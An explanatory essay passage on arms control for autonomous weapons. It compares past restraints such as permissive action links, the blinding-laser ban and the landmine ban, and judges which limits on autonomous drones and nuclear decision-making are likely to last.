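Permissive action links on nuclear weapons are a control that the owner wanted. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered the military to fit these locks to American nuclear weapons in Europe. They prevent a weapon from being armed until someone enters a code that higher authorities control. Washington feared that an allied force or a rogue officer might use a weapon without permission, so it had reason to install the locks without knowing whether the Soviet Union had any.

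Even so, the US Navy long kept such locks off its submarine missiles, partly because a submarine might not receive the code in a war. Armies most want autonomous drones where communications are similarly unreliable. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set the unlock code of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force denied it. If Blair was right, the locks gave the president only nominal control.

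### Which limits are likely to last

Scharre and Lamberth compared past attempts at arms control and found that states are more willing to give up a weapon when its military value seems low and its effects seem especially horrible. Success also depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can check that others obey it, and how many countries must cooperate.

| Restraint | Military cost of accepting it | What the rule depends on | Who has to cooperate | Result |
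|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | What the weapon's designer intended | States able to build military lasers | Has largely held |
| Landmines, 1997 | Moderate, but high for states that fear a land invasion | Whether the victim sets off the mine | Any army that may fight on land | Most members remain; five have left |
| Permissive action links, 1962 | Low, except where the code might not arrive | Whether someone has entered the code | The weapon's owner | Still in use |
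| Proposed limits on autonomous weapons | High where jamming is heavy or pilots are scarce | Whether software selects the target | Every army with drones, and armed groups | Not yet agreed |

By these standards, a general ban on autonomous weapons would probably not last. Jamming and the shortage of pilots give these weapons a military value that blinding lasers never had. Many people find it repugnant for a machine to decide to kill, but an autonomous drone causes the same injuries as a piloted one, whereas a blinding laser causes an injury that people fear in its own right. A ban would also need to cover many countries, because a state can build a basic autonomous drone from cheap parts, and armed groups will not take part in the Geneva talks.

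Narrower limits have better prospects. The Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people sets a clear rule for engineers, who would have to leave people out of the software's list of targets. Armies would still give up a lot, since much of the fighting in Ukraine is against soldiers on foot. They would give up less by keeping unsupervised drones out of towns far from the front, and outsiders could see many of the violations. Each side would also have a reason to comply if it expected the other to retaliate against its own towns, although Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities suggest that this reason is often too weak.

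The easiest limits to keep are those that each government would want even without a treaty. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement includes no means of verification, but neither leader would want to hand that decision to software, and each country can honor the statement without knowing whether the other does.
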